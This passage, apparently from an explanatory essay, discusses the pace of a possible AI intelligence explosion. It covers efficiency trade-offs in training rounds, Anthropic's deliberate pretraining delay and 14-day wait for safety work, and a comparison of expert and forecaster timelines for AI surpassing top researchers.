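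A laboratory can use a gain in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training runs or to improve models, but the more it uses for one, the less remains for the other. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory with four-month runs can train an equally good model in two months, or keep the run at four months and get the benefit of twice as much training. If efficiency quadruples, it can halve the run and still double the effective training. Rounds can therefore get shorter while models improve, but only if efficiency grows fast enough for both.

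Better chips would help, and this loop could be powerful given the high returns to chip research in Davidson and colleagues' model. But it is slower, because new chips have to be manufactured and installed in a data centre before they can train anything. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

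Safety work can also lengthen a round, and Anthropic has started to lengthen its own deliberately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to make time for security and alignment work. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in capabilities research.

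Anthropic's six-week training delay probably won't postpone dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so its researchers will have more improvements ready when the training starts.

The 14-day wait would matter more in a fast explosion than it does now. It adds about 8% to a round that takes six months, but it would double one that takes two weeks. If the wait applied to every loop at Anthropic, there could be at most 26 rounds a year, and a vertical asymptote would be impossible by the reasoning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even so, 26 rounds that each made AI 20% more capable would multiply its capability by more than 100. The wait also doesn't apply to other companies,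 and it covers new models, not improvements to an existing model's scaffold.

### When it might happen

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward on November 10 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the person with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecasts are no more reliable than that estimate.

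Others who follow the field closely have similar expectations. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought early this year that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind within three months, largely because of AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as next year (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

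Larger panels have given much lower odds and later dates. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely growth in effective compute was to triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

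Definitions alone can't explain the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project, because the project's milestone, surpassing top experts at virtually every task, is at least as demanding as the panel's. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and newer evidence would probably have made some of its dates earlier, but they would have to move by about twenty years to close the gap.
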